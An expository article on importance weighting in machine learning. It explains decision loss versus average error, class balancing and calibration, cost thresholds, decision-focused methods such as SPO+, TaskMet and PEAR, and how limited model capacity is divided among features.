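# Importance-weighted loss and decision-relevant error in learned models

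## Average error, decision loss and importance weights

A learned model, such as a spam filter or a medical risk score, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers usually train a model to make its average error small and judge it by the same measure. This works well when all errors do about the same harm. When some errors do far more harm than others, a model with a low average error can still lead to poor decisions, because common cases dominate the average and the most harmful errors may occur in rare ones. Importance weighting, a common remedy, multiplies errors by different numbers so that some count more than others.

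The loss on a single example measures how far the prediction is from the truth. It may be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between the predicted and actual temperatures. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) distinguish the expected error, the mean loss over all the cases that could occur, from the empirical error, the mean loss over the examples at hand. Nobody can compute the expected error, so training reduces the empirical error instead. If the examples are a random sample of the cases the model will meet, the empirical error of a given model is an unbiased estimate of its expected error. In both errors, each kind of case counts in proportion to its frequency, and "average error" here covers both.

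Average error measures how accurate predictions are, but people mostly want predictions in order to act on them. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, defines the decision loss, or regret, as the cost of the action that the prediction led to minus the cost of the best available action, with both costs based on what actually happened. In Liu's example, a traveller chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a single number x. The traveller should switch routes at about x = 1, where the expected cost of the uncertain route crosses 1. The straight line with the smallest squared error fits the data well over the whole range from 0 to 8, but it crosses 1 at about x = 4, so a traveller who relies on it takes the wrong route when x is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits the data less well but crosses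 1 at about x = 1, so it leads to nearly the best possible decisions.

For example, suppose a traveller can take a route that costs 1 or a route whose cost is uncertain. If the uncertain route will cost 5 and the model predicts 3, the prediction is off by 2, but the traveller still avoids the route and the decision loss is zero. If the uncertain route will cost 1.3 and the model predicts 0.9, the prediction is off by only 0.4, but the traveller takes that route and loses 0.3.

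### What each kind of case contributes

An importance weight is any number that multiplies the loss on an example, a feature or a state. If the number expresses how much an error costs the decision, it is a decision weight. Sort the data into kinds of case, and the weighted total becomes a sum with one term for each kind:

frequency × average size of the error × weight

Ordinary average error is the same sum with every weight equal to 1. A rare kind of case then contributes little to the total, even if the model handles it badly.

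In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 9,990 are routine and 10 are critical. Missing a routine case causes a loss of 1 unit, and missing a critical case causes a loss of 1,000. Handling a case correctly adds no loss, so these figures are decision losses.

| | Routine cases missed | Critical cases missed | Average error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 1 | 2.01% | 1,200 |
| Model B | 100 | 5 | 1.05% | 5,100 |

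Model B makes about half as many errors as Model A but has more than four times the loss. Missing all ten critical cases would add only 0.1 percentage points to average error. With weights of 1 for routine cases and 1,000 for critical ones, the ten critical cases carry 10,000 of the 19,990 units of weight, or about half. The weight does not have to be exact to rank the models correctly. Model A misses 100 more routine cases and four fewer critical ones, so it has the lower loss whenever a critical miss is weighted more than 25 times as heavily as a routine one.

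The reversal also occurs with less extreme numbers. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which 20% of cases are positive and a missed positive costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "negative" is right 80% of the time. A second classifier finds 15 of every 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms per 100 cases, so it is right 65% of the time. If a false alarm costs 1, the first classifier costs 180 per 100 cases and the second costs 75. Lombardo and colleagues point out that accuracy fails here because the costs are unequal. If both errors cost the same, the first classifier would be better, even with positives this rare.

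A single weight for a whole class is an average, since losing one customer may matter far more than losing another. In simulations of customers leaving a company, Lombardo and colleagues found that ranking classifiers by class-wide weights gave much the same order as ranking them by the true costs. The agreement broke down when roughly 2% of the customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue, because the loss then depended much more on which customers the model got wrong than on how many.

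### Three reasons for using a weight

People multiply losses by weights for several purposes, and researchers often conflate them. In the 10,000-case example, the purpose of the weight of 1,000 is to represent the harm done by a miss.

Weights can also correct for a mismatch between the training data and the cases the model will be used on. The weight on an input is then a density ratio, which is how often the input occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the training data. Kimura and Hino show that multiplying each loss by this ratio and averaging over the training data gives the average loss in use, because the training frequencies cancel. The ratio doesn't depend on how much harm an error does, so a kind of input on which errors are harmless still gets a large weight if it is much rarer in the training data than in use.

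Class balancing gives every class the same total weight, regardless of size. In the example, each critical case would get 999 times the weight of a routine one, based only on class sizes. Lombardo and colleagues work out that, for balancing to minimise decision loss as well, the ratio of the loss from missing a rare case to the loss from the opposite error must match the ratio of the common class's size to the rare class's size. The 10,000-case example happens to meet this condition almost exactly, with ratios of 1,000 and 999. It would not meet the condition if the loss from a critical miss were only 20. Model B would then have the lower total loss, at 200 against 220, but balanced weights would still favour model A by a wide margin.

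The same weight can serve more than one purpose, which makes the purposes easy to confuse. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) give pneumonia a weight of 99 to 1 when training a model on chest X-rays. They note that the harm of a missed diagnosis, the scarcity of pneumonia in the data, or both could justify this weight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) presents cost-sensitive learning as a remedy for imbalance and uses "cost" and "weight" interchangeably.

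Weights that correct for unrepresentative data need to be distinguished from weights that reflect the seriousness of errors, because the two are multiplied together. Suppose engineers collect extra critical cases until these make up half of the training set, although they are only one in a thousand cases in use. To correct for this, critical cases must be weighted against ordinary ones at 1 to 999. If errors on critical cases are 1,000 times as serious, they must also be weighted at 1,000 to 1. The product is close to 1, so the training set needs no weights. An engineer who applied only the weight of 1,000 would overweight the critical cases by a factor of about 1,000, because the extra cases already give them the influence they need.

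### Weights over inputs

What a weight does to a model depends on whether it is attached to inputs or to outcomes. The input is the information that the model has when it makes its prediction. If the weight depends only on the input, the weighted average error is a sum over inputs x:

Σ p(x) · w(x) · L(x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of input x, w(x) is its weight, and L(x) is the expected loss of the model's prediction there. If the model can set its prediction at each input independently, the sum is smallest when every term is smallest. Multiplying a term by a positive weight does not change which prediction minimises it. With squared error, for instance, the best prediction at x is the average outcome at x, whether the weight is 1 or 1,000. The weights also make no difference for a less flexible model if the functions it can represent include the true relation between inputs and outcomes,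 because that function minimises every term at once.

When a model cannot fit every case exactly, reducing its error on some cases can increase its error on others. Suppose the correct prediction is 0 for 9,990 routine cases and 10 for 10 critical ones. A model with a separate parameter for each kind of case can fit both values exactly under any positive weights. A model with a single parameter must make the same prediction for all 10,000 cases, and the weighted mean minimizes its weighted squared error. This mean is 0.01 with equal weights and about 5 if each critical case has weight 1,000 and each routine case has weight 1.

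Statisticians have studied how weighting changes a fitted model since a paper by Shimodaira in 2000, whose results Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) summarise and extend in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* The textbook example is fitting a straight line to a curve. For y = x², the best line is y = x − 1/6 between 0 and 1, and y = 3x − 13/6 between 1 and 2. At x = 2, the two lines give about 1.8 and 3.8, while the true value is 4. Shifting weight from the lower interval to the upper one moves the fit from the first line towards the second. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove a general version for kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple linear models and very flexible ones. As the data grow, the fitted function approaches the best approximation in the model class, and the weights determine which approximation is best. If the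 class contains the true function, every weighting they consider leads to the same fit. They add that extra parameters bring a model class closer to containing the true function, which would explain why large models often seem less sensitive to a change in the inputs.

These results apply as the data grow without limit. With a finite sample, weights affect the fit even when the model class contains the truth, and they can easily make it worse. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study models with a fixed set of parameters whose inputs in use differ from those in training. They prove that when the model class contains the truth, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, is optimal up to a constant factor in the worst case. Weighting the likelihood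 by density ratios means more data is needed to do as well. One reason is that large weights let a few examples and their noise dominate the fit. By the usual formula, 10,000 cases weighted as in the example above have an effective sample size of only about 40.

The conclusion changes if the model class does not contain the true model. Ge and colleagues show that unweighted maximum likelihood then fails, and that the weighted version is optimal under certain worst-case conditions if the density ratio is bounded. They regard large modern models as expressive enough to nearly contain the true model. That may be fair for the largest models, but it is less plausible for a model shrunk to run on a phone. Liu similarly reports that training directly on decision loss can outperform ordinary training when the class lacks the true model, but uses data less efficiently when the class contains it.

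Weights can also matter when optimization is incomplete. A training run that stops early has reduced some errors more than others, and heavier weights make the errors they multiply shrink faster. The weights can therefore affect the model that an unfinished run produces, even if a finished run would have produced the same model regardless. So weights over inputs matter to the extent that capacity, data or optimization is lacking. Limited capacity is the most direct case, because the weights then help determine which features the model represents well.

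### Weights over outcomes

The weight of 1,000 in the example could belong to either type. If the input reveals that a case is critical, as when a camera image shows a child on the road, the weight is on inputs. If the model has to predict whether a case is critical, as with a tumour that may be malignant, the weight is on outcomes. A weight on outcomes changes the best prediction even for a model with unlimited capacity and data.

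Suppose that patients with certain symptoms have a disease with probability q, and that training multiplies the loss on the diseased patients by w. With log loss, the standard choice for probabilities, the expected weighted loss of predicting p is −w·q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

Autor and colleagues derive the same result for any number of classes. The predicted probability of each class is its weight times its true probability, divided by the sum of those products across all classes. With a weight of 99, a true probability of 1% becomes a prediction of 50%, and 10% becomes 92%. The weight has no effect only when the outcome is certain (q = 0 or q = 1).

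Choosing the class with the higher distorted prediction means treating everyone whose true probability of disease is above 1%, which is the right cutoff if missing a disease is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In principle, the distortion can be reversed by dividing each prediction by its weight and rescaling, which recovers q. But the model's output is no longer calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match observed frequencies. A doctor who reads 50% as a one-in-two chance of disease will be badly misled, because the true probability is 1%.

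Changing the class proportions in the training data has the same effect on the best prediction as weighting the classes in the loss. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a formula for two classes that gives the change in the proportion of negative examples needed for an ordinary learning method to make the cost-sensitive decision. But he also argued that such changes have little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

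Clinical data show that balancing the classes worsens calibration. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, after making the classes equal in size by deleting common cases, duplicating rare ones or generating synthetic ones. In one dataset, 4.0% of the adults had undiagnosed diabetes. Balancing that dataset acts like giving those adults a weight of 24, so by the formula a true risk of 4% should come out as 50% and a risk of 10% as 73%. Higher risks still get higher predictions, so the order of the patients should not change. The measurements fit this well. Across the datasets, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the event above a random patient without it fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between predicted probability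 and outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) had found the same with logistic regression, a simple linear model. The corrections did not improve ranking, and they made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, more so the rarer it was. Andersen and colleagues note that lowering the probability at which the model raises an alarm is often a simpler way to catch more of the rare cases than changing the training data.

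## Deriving the weights from the decision

How high a predicted risk must be before it pays to act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability q. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive and costs c_FP. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative and costs c_FN. Treatment then has an expected cost of (1 − q)·c_FP, and no treatment has an expected cost of q·c_FN, so treatment is cheaper when

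q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan gave this rule in his 2001 paper on cost-sensitive learning. At costs of 99 to 1, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, as in the earlier disease example. Correct decisions can have costs too, since treating a sick patient also takes time and money. The formula still holds if c_FP and c_FN stand for how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one.

The same algebra gives the size of the decision loss. A prediction on the wrong side of the threshold leads to the wrong action, which adds (c_FP + c_FN) × |q − threshold| to the expected loss. A prediction on the right side adds nothing, however inaccurate it is. Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of 99, so the threshold is 1%. If a patient's true risk is 2% and the model predicts 0.5%, the doctor wrongly withholds treatment, which adds 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 1 to the expected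 loss. If the true risk is 50% and the model predicts 40%, the doctor correctly treats the patient, and the error adds no loss.

Since the costs affect only the threshold, engineers can also train a model without weights and apply the costs to its predictions later (ex post weighting). This works if the predictions are accurate near the threshold, which depends partly on the loss used in training.

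### The costs implicit in ordinary losses

A proper scoring rule is a loss on predicted probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. Log loss and squared error are the best-known examples. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that such a loss is a weighted sum of decision losses, one for each possible threshold. Andreas Buja and colleagues used this result in 2005 to design losses for particular decisions.

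To see how the mixture works, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. At a threshold of t, a false alarm then costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. A model that predicts p misses a sick patient at every threshold above p, and raises a false alarm for a healthy patient at every threshold below p. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total loss is

for a sick patient: ∫ (1 − t)·w(t) dt, from p to 1

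for a healthy patient: ∫ t·w(t) dt, from 0 to p

Setting w(t) = 2 at every threshold gives (1 − p)² and p², which is squared error. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −log p and −log(1 − p), which is log loss.

Squared error therefore weights all thresholds equally, while log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Under log loss, a threshold of 1% has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. The thresholds from 0.5% to 2% have as much total weight as those from 33% to 67%, whereas squared error gives the middle range more than 20 times the weight of the lower range. The last two columns show this effect for the two patients above, giving the expected increase in each loss from predicting the wrong probability instead of the true one.

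| Patient | Decision loss | Extra squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk 2%, predicted 0.5% | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.013 |
| True risk 50%, predicted 40% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |

Squared error penalises the harmless mistake about 44 times as heavily as the harmful one. Log loss penalises it only 1.6 times as heavily, so it is a better default when the threshold is low, but it still penalises the wrong mistake more heavily.

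Buja and colleagues proposed a family of weights, t^(a−1)·(1 − t)^(b−1), that includes log loss (a = b = 0) and squared error (a = b = 1). Other values of a and b can move the weight towards the threshold that matters for the decision. Every loss in the family is lowest at the true probability, so, as with weights on inputs, the choice matters mainly when the model can't fit all cases well. If all the weight is at a single threshold, improving a prediction lowers the loss only when the prediction crosses that threshold. The same problem arises in decisions with many possible actions.

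### Errors that cost nothing

A delivery company has to choose one route out of thousands, and an investor has to divide money among many stocks. In such cases a model usually predicts the costs, and a separate program, called a solver, finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging the model by the plan that results. Their Smart Predict-then-Optimize (SPO) loss is

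SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the list of predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) is the plan that the solver picks from the predictions. This is the regret defined earlier, written for plans whose total cost is a sum of individual costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that counting mistakes in a yes/no classification is a special case of this regret. If any tied plan could count as the model's choice, a model could get zero regret by predicting a cost of zero for everything, which makes all plans tie. They therefore assume that the solver picks the tied plan with the highest true cost.

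Suppose that a driver can take route 1, which will cost 10, or route 2, which will cost 12.

| Forecast (route 1, route 2) | Mean squared error | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 30) | 194 | 1 | 0 |
| (11.5, 11) | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

Any forecast that puts route 1 below route 2 leads to the right choice. Liu describes the general pattern for plans with linear costs and constraints. The possible cost lists divide into cone-shaped regions, one for each plan that can have the lowest cost. An error causes no loss if the forecast stays in the same region as the true costs, and multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number never changes the region. If an error moves the forecast into another region, the loss is the difference between the two plans' true costs.

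Small errors are still safer than large ones. The forecast nearest to (10, 12) that could change the driver's choice is (11, 11), so a forecast with a mean squared error below 1 can't change it. Liu proves that regret is at most the prediction error multiplied by the size of the set of plans, each measured in a suitable way, so accurate predictions guarantee good decisions.

The distance to the nearest boundary also shows where more data would help. If the uncertainty around a forecast is smaller than this distance, every plausible cost list leads to the same plan, and further measurements can't improve the decision. Liu recommends collecting data on cases near a boundary instead of on those with the most uncertain predictions.

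With linear costs, the solver needs only the average of each cost, but the average is not enough when overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. A shop that pays 1 to stock an item and loses 4 for each sale it can't fill should order the 75th percentile of demand. Liu derives the general formula for the percentile, (lost-sale cost − ordering cost)/lost-sale cost. A model can learn this percentile by training on absolute error with underestimates weighted three times as heavily as overestimates, because running short by one item costs a net 3 and overstocking by one costs 1. Not every decision has such a simple substitute for the average, and Liu cites counterexamples with several products in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order.

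### Why regret is hard to train on

Most models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Regret rarely provides such a direction, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the forecast for route 1 stays at 11.5, regret is 2 whenever the forecast for route 2 is below 11.5 and 0 whenever it is above. The slope is zero at a forecast of 11, which is almost high enough, and also at a forecast of 3, which is far too low. Liu shows that averaging over uncertain true costs doesn't solve the problem, because the expected regret of a forecast is also flat almost everywhere. Searching without gradients is hard too. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that minimising regret is at least as difficult as minimising the number of classification errors, which can be computationally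 intractable.

One fix is to approximate the gradient of regret and add some squared error to the loss. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, measured both gradients while training a model to allocate an advertising budget. The two often pointed in conflicting directions, and the gradient of the prediction error was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as that of the decision loss, so a simple sum of the two losses trains the model almost entirely on prediction error. Jeon and colleagues instead scale both gradients to the same length before combining them, and in one version they reduce the influence of the prediction error as training goes on. They report lower regret and more stable training on three problems.

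### Three ways to make the loss trainable

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with an upper bound that has a useful slope, which they call SPO+. Write z(c) for the cost of the cheapest plan when the costs are c. For any number α, regret equals the largest value of (c − αĉ)·w among the plans w that are optimal for the forecast, plus α·z(ĉ), minus z(c). They then let w range over all allowed plans, set α to 2, and replace z(ĉ) with the forecast cost of the plan that is truly best. Each change can only raise the value or leave it the same. The result is

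SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − z(c)

For the two routes this simplifies to max(0, 2 − 2d), where d is the forecast for route 2 minus the forecast for route 1. The forecast (2, 30) has a loss of 0. The forecast (11.5, 11) has d = −0.5 and a loss of 3, above its regret of 2. Gradient descent lowers the forecast for route 1 and raises the forecast for route 2 until d reaches 1, half the true gap of 2. If the true gap were 20, training would continue until d reached 10, so choices with more at stake get a wider safety margin. In the yes/no case, SPO+ is the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers.

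Minimising an upper bound doesn't always minimise the quantity below it. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the full distribution of the data is available and, among other mild conditions, the costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) bounds how much regret can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum, and shows that training on enough data makes low regret very likely.

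*TaskMet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps squared error but learns the weights in it. If e is the vector of prediction errors on an example with input x, the training loss is eᵀΛ(x)e, where Λ(x) is a matrix of importance weights produced by a second neural network. The diagonal entries set how much each predicted quantity counts, and the other entries set how errors in different quantities combine. Because Λ depends on x, some examples can count more than others. Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the prediction model for a while with the current weights. The second calculates how a small change in the weights would have altered the trained model and its decision loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

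In TaskMet, the decision loss affects the model only through the weights. The model still learns to predict the real quantities, and with unlimited capacity and data it would reach the same predictions as ordinary training. But the weighted loss penalizes an error equally in both directions, so it can't reproduce the free regions exactly. For the two routes, weights that measure only the error in the cost difference would still give the forecast (2, 30) a much larger loss than (11.5, 11). Bansal and colleagues also warn that learning can be unstable. Bad gradients can make the weights collapse, after which the predictions may not recover.

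Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, calculate the gradient of regret directly for problems in which the best plan changes smoothly with the costs. They find that it is the prediction error with the irrelevant parts removed and the rest rescaled:

gradient of regret = P·(ĉ − c)

The matrix P removes every part of the error that can't change the plan under the constraints that currently limit it. It enlarges the remaining error in directions where a small change in costs causes a large change in the plan. Lee and colleagues call their method PEAR, for "Projected Error As Regret-gradient".

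The choice between two routes doesn't change smoothly with the forecast, so the method first adds a small penalty that favours mixed plans. For example, a fleet of vans can split between the routes. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared shares, the forecast (11.5, 11) sends a quarter of the vans along route 1. The errors are 1.5 and −1. Their average, 0.25, raises both forecasts equally and doesn't affect the split. PEAR subtracts this average, leaving 1.25 and −1.25, so training lowers the forecast for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. With the forecast (2, 30), all the vans take route 1 and a small change in the forecast would not move any of them, so the gradient is zero despite the large errors.

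A zero gradient is appropriate when the plan is right, but it also occurs when the plan is wrong by a wide margin. For problems with linear costs, Lee and colleagues' method can therefore add back some of the error that the projection removed, so that the model keeps updating until its choice of plan becomes sensitive to the forecast again. The method may thus follow a mixture of the regret gradient and ordinary prediction error.

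### Measured gains

The largest gains occur when the model is too simple for the data. In one artificial test, Bansal and colleagues fitted a straight line to values that follow 10x³ − 6.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The task was to pick the most valuable of 50 items. The true value is highest at x = 1, but the curve falls in the middle, so the line with the smallest squared error slopes slightly downwards and picks items near x = −1, where the value is lowest. On a scale where 0 is a random choice and 1 is a perfect one, this line scored −0.96. Training with TaskMet produced a line that slopes upwards and scored 0.96, while mean squared error rose from 2.30 to 2.89. Much of that rise was unnecessary, because a line with a very slight upward slope would have ranked the items the same way with an error of about 2.37.

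Gains were smaller or absent in more realistic tasks. In a task of choosing two websites for an advertisement, ordinary training scored 0.54 and TaskMet scored 0.83. Training directly on an approximate decision loss did better still, at 0.91, but its prediction error was about 17 times that of ordinary training, while TaskMet's was about twice. In a portfolio task, TaskMet and ordinary training both scored 0.33, and training only on the decision loss scored 0.25. Bansal and colleagues explain that good decisions in this task depended mostly on predicting the stocks accurately, so there was little irrelevant error to ignore.

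Lee and colleagues compared the methods on finding the shortest path through a grid with 40 road segments. They generated the costs from polynomials of increasing degree but always used a linear model, so the mismatch between model and data grew with the degree. The table shows regret as a percentage of the cost of the best paths, averaged over five runs.

| Training loss | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
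|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14 | 1.97 | 6.56 | 15.43 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 4.40 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.77 | 2.14 | 4.25 |

At degree 8, both decision-focused methods reduced regret by more than two thirds. The difference in regret between SPO+ and PEAR is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is no good reason to prefer either method. PEAR trained faster than SPO+, taking 24 to 38 seconds against 42 to 49. Training on squared error took 6 to 9 seconds. PEAR had a clearer lead when the task was to fill a knapsack with the most valuable items. With a little noise in the values, regret was 2.33% for squared error, 0.81% for SPO+ and 0.49% for PEAR. With much more noise, it was 3.24%, 1.77% and 1.58%.

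The gain was small on real data. For portfolios of large American companies between 2010 and 2024, regret fell from 90.8% with squared error to 85.4% with PEAR, with a standard deviation of about 7 points across PEAR's runs. The average annual return rose from 38% to 59%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points. Five runs on one period of market history are weak evidence that an investor would see such a difference again.

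### When it is better to predict first

All the shortest-path results above come from models that could not represent the true costs. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that ordinary prediction followed by optimization learns faster when the model class contains the truth. This resembles the finding by Ge and colleagues that weighting by density ratios wastes data when a model is well specified.

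In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, the cost rises linearly with an input x and crosses zero at an unknown point. The best action switches at that point, so the model only has to find it. Least squares uses the size of every observed cost to estimate where the line crosses zero. A method that directly minimises regret on the data can't distinguish two crossing points that lie between the same neighbouring observations, because both lead to the same actions on every training example. In 500 simulations at each of many sample sizes, ten times as much data reduced regret about tenfold with least squares, but less than fivefold with direct minimisation.

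They prove a general version for decisions with linear costs. The speed of learning depends on a number a, which is larger when near-ties between the best plan and the next best are rarer. With n examples, their bounds on regret shrink roughly in proportion to

predicting first: n^(−(1 + a)/2)

minimising regret directly: n^(−(1 + a)/(2 + a))

With a = 1, as in the simple example, the exponents are −1 and −2/3, which match the simulations. If near-ties can be arbitrarily common (a = 0), both exponents are −1/2 and the advantage disappears. Hu and colleagues also prove that direct minimisation can't be faster in the worst case if it relies only on the set of possible decision rules. Liu cites several papers on this slower learning, including a 2023 paper by Elmachtoub and colleagues that extends the comparison to nonlinear costs.

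Hu and colleagues then compared squared error with SPO+ on their own shortest-path problem, also with 40 road segments, using up to 1,000 training examples. With a linear model that contained all the right terms, squared error could achieve lower regret. With a linear model that lacked them, SPO+ had lower regret, although it was sometimes still high. They also tried a flexible kernel model, which can approximate many shapes without a preset formula. Squared error then did almost as well as with the correct formula, and SPO+ did worse. Part of that difference may come from the optimizer, because training the kernel model with SPO+ was so slow that they switched to an approximate method for samples larger than 500.

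This suggests replacing a model that is too simple before changing its loss, but the evidence is mixed. In shortest-path experiments by Elmachtoub and Grigas, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear. A flexible model needs enough data to outperform a simple one. Some models also have to stay simple, because people must be able to follow how they reach a prediction or because they run on small hardware. For these models, a decision-focused loss is at least designed to find the best decisions they can produce.

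The proof that SPO+ leads to minimal regret assumes that the model class contains the truth, as Hu and colleagues note, and they expect predicting first to do better in that case anyway. The proof therefore doesn't cover the mismatched models for which SPO+ has shown its largest gains, and the support for those gains comes from experiments. They also ask why anyone who accepts that the cost model is wrong should keep it instead of training a model to choose actions directly. One answer they offer is that predicting costs and passing them to a solver is an easy way to produce plans that satisfy the constraints.

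Predicting first and then deciding seems less promising when costs are nonlinear, because the forecaster may have to estimate a whole probability distribution instead of an average. Learning the decision directly can then be more practical.

Predictions are easier to reuse when the model is trained for accuracy rather than for a particular decision. A planner can inspect a forecast of travel times, question it, or use it in a different problem when the constraints change. Lee and colleagues tested trained models on changed problems. When they swapped the start and destination in the shortest-path problem, regret rose sharply for the decision-focused methods, and the model trained on squared error held up best. It had weighted all roads equally, including those that didn't matter for the original trip. Squared error also held up best when investors could bet against stocks. It did worse than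 the decision-focused methods in the knapsack problem with reduced capacity, perhaps because that task still depended on ranking the same items by value.

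## How limited capacity is divided among features

A model with limited capacity must divide that capacity among features. A feature is any property that varies from case to case, such as the speed of a car or the presence of a child on the road. The best division is easiest to calculate when capacity is measured in bits.

### Dividing bits

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest error that a given number of bits allows. Suppose a feature follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ². With no bits at all, the best guess is the average, and the mean squared error is σ². Each bit spent on the feature divides that error by four, so R bits leave an error of

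D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

A code reaches this limit only if it encodes many cases together, which also allows a feature to use a fraction of a bit per case.

Now let several independent features share the bits, with an importance weight w_i on the squared error of feature i. A small increase in a feature's bits lowers its weighted error in proportion to w_i·D_i. If this product is larger for one feature than for another, moving bits to the first lowers the total. In the best division, the product therefore has the same value θ for every feature that gets bits. A feature whose weighted variance is below θ gets none, and its error stays equal to its variance:

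D_i = min(θ/w_i, σ_i²)

Engineers call this rule reverse water-filling, with θ as the water level. When bits are very scarce and the weights are equal, only the feature with the largest variance gets any, as *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows.

For example, suppose there are 2 bits to divide between two features. The routine feature has a variance of 1, and the rare one has a variance of 0.01, as would a feature that is absent in 99% of cases and has a size of about 1 in the rest.

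| Weight on the rare feature | Bits (routine, rare) | Routine error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

With equal weights, the routine feature still has an error of 0.0625 after using both bits. That is more than six times the error from ignoring the rare feature, so the rare feature would get no bits unless the budget exceeded about 3.3 bits. A weight of 100 on the rare feature gives both features a weighted variance of 1, and they split the bits equally. The unweighted total error rises from 0.0725 to 0.2525, but the weighted total falls from 1.0625 to 0.5.

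The weight doesn't have to be precise. The two features share the bits at any weight between 6.25 and 1,600, and within that range, quadrupling the weight moves only half a bit from one feature to the other. If the right weight is 100 and an engineer uses 50, the weighted total error is only 6% higher than necessary.

Weighting the error in this way goes back to David Sakrison in the 1960s. According to *On the Rate Distortion Function of Certain Sources*, he wanted to preserve the fine and fragile features of a signal, which can disappear when a code minimises only squared error. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) uses his result that the weighted problem is equivalent to an unweighted problem on a transformed signal. For independent features, the transformation multiplies each feature by the square root of its weight, so a weight of 100 has the same effect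 as making the feature ten times larger.

The Gaussian formula treats a rare feature as one that varies little, but a feature that is usually absent is also easier to compress. A yes/no feature present in 1% of cases takes only about 0.08 bits per case to store exactly. Neural networks can save capacity in a similar way, although they mostly have to divide dimensions rather than bits.

### Ignored, shared or separate

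Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a very small network at the AI company Anthropic. The network compresses a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the features:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce

Σ I_i · (x_i − x̂_i)²

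where I_i is an importance weight on feature i.

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Features with perpendicular directions don't affect each other, but a space with m dimensions has only m perpendicular directions. If the network stores more than m features, some directions overlap, and the presence of one feature distorts the value the network computes for another. This distortion is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

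Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to represent five features with different importance weights. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important ones as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

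*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports the same pattern in a somewhat larger network, with 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and each importance weight was 10% smaller than the one before. The network stored 22 features well and almost completely dropped the other 10, whose weights were all less than a tenth of the largest.

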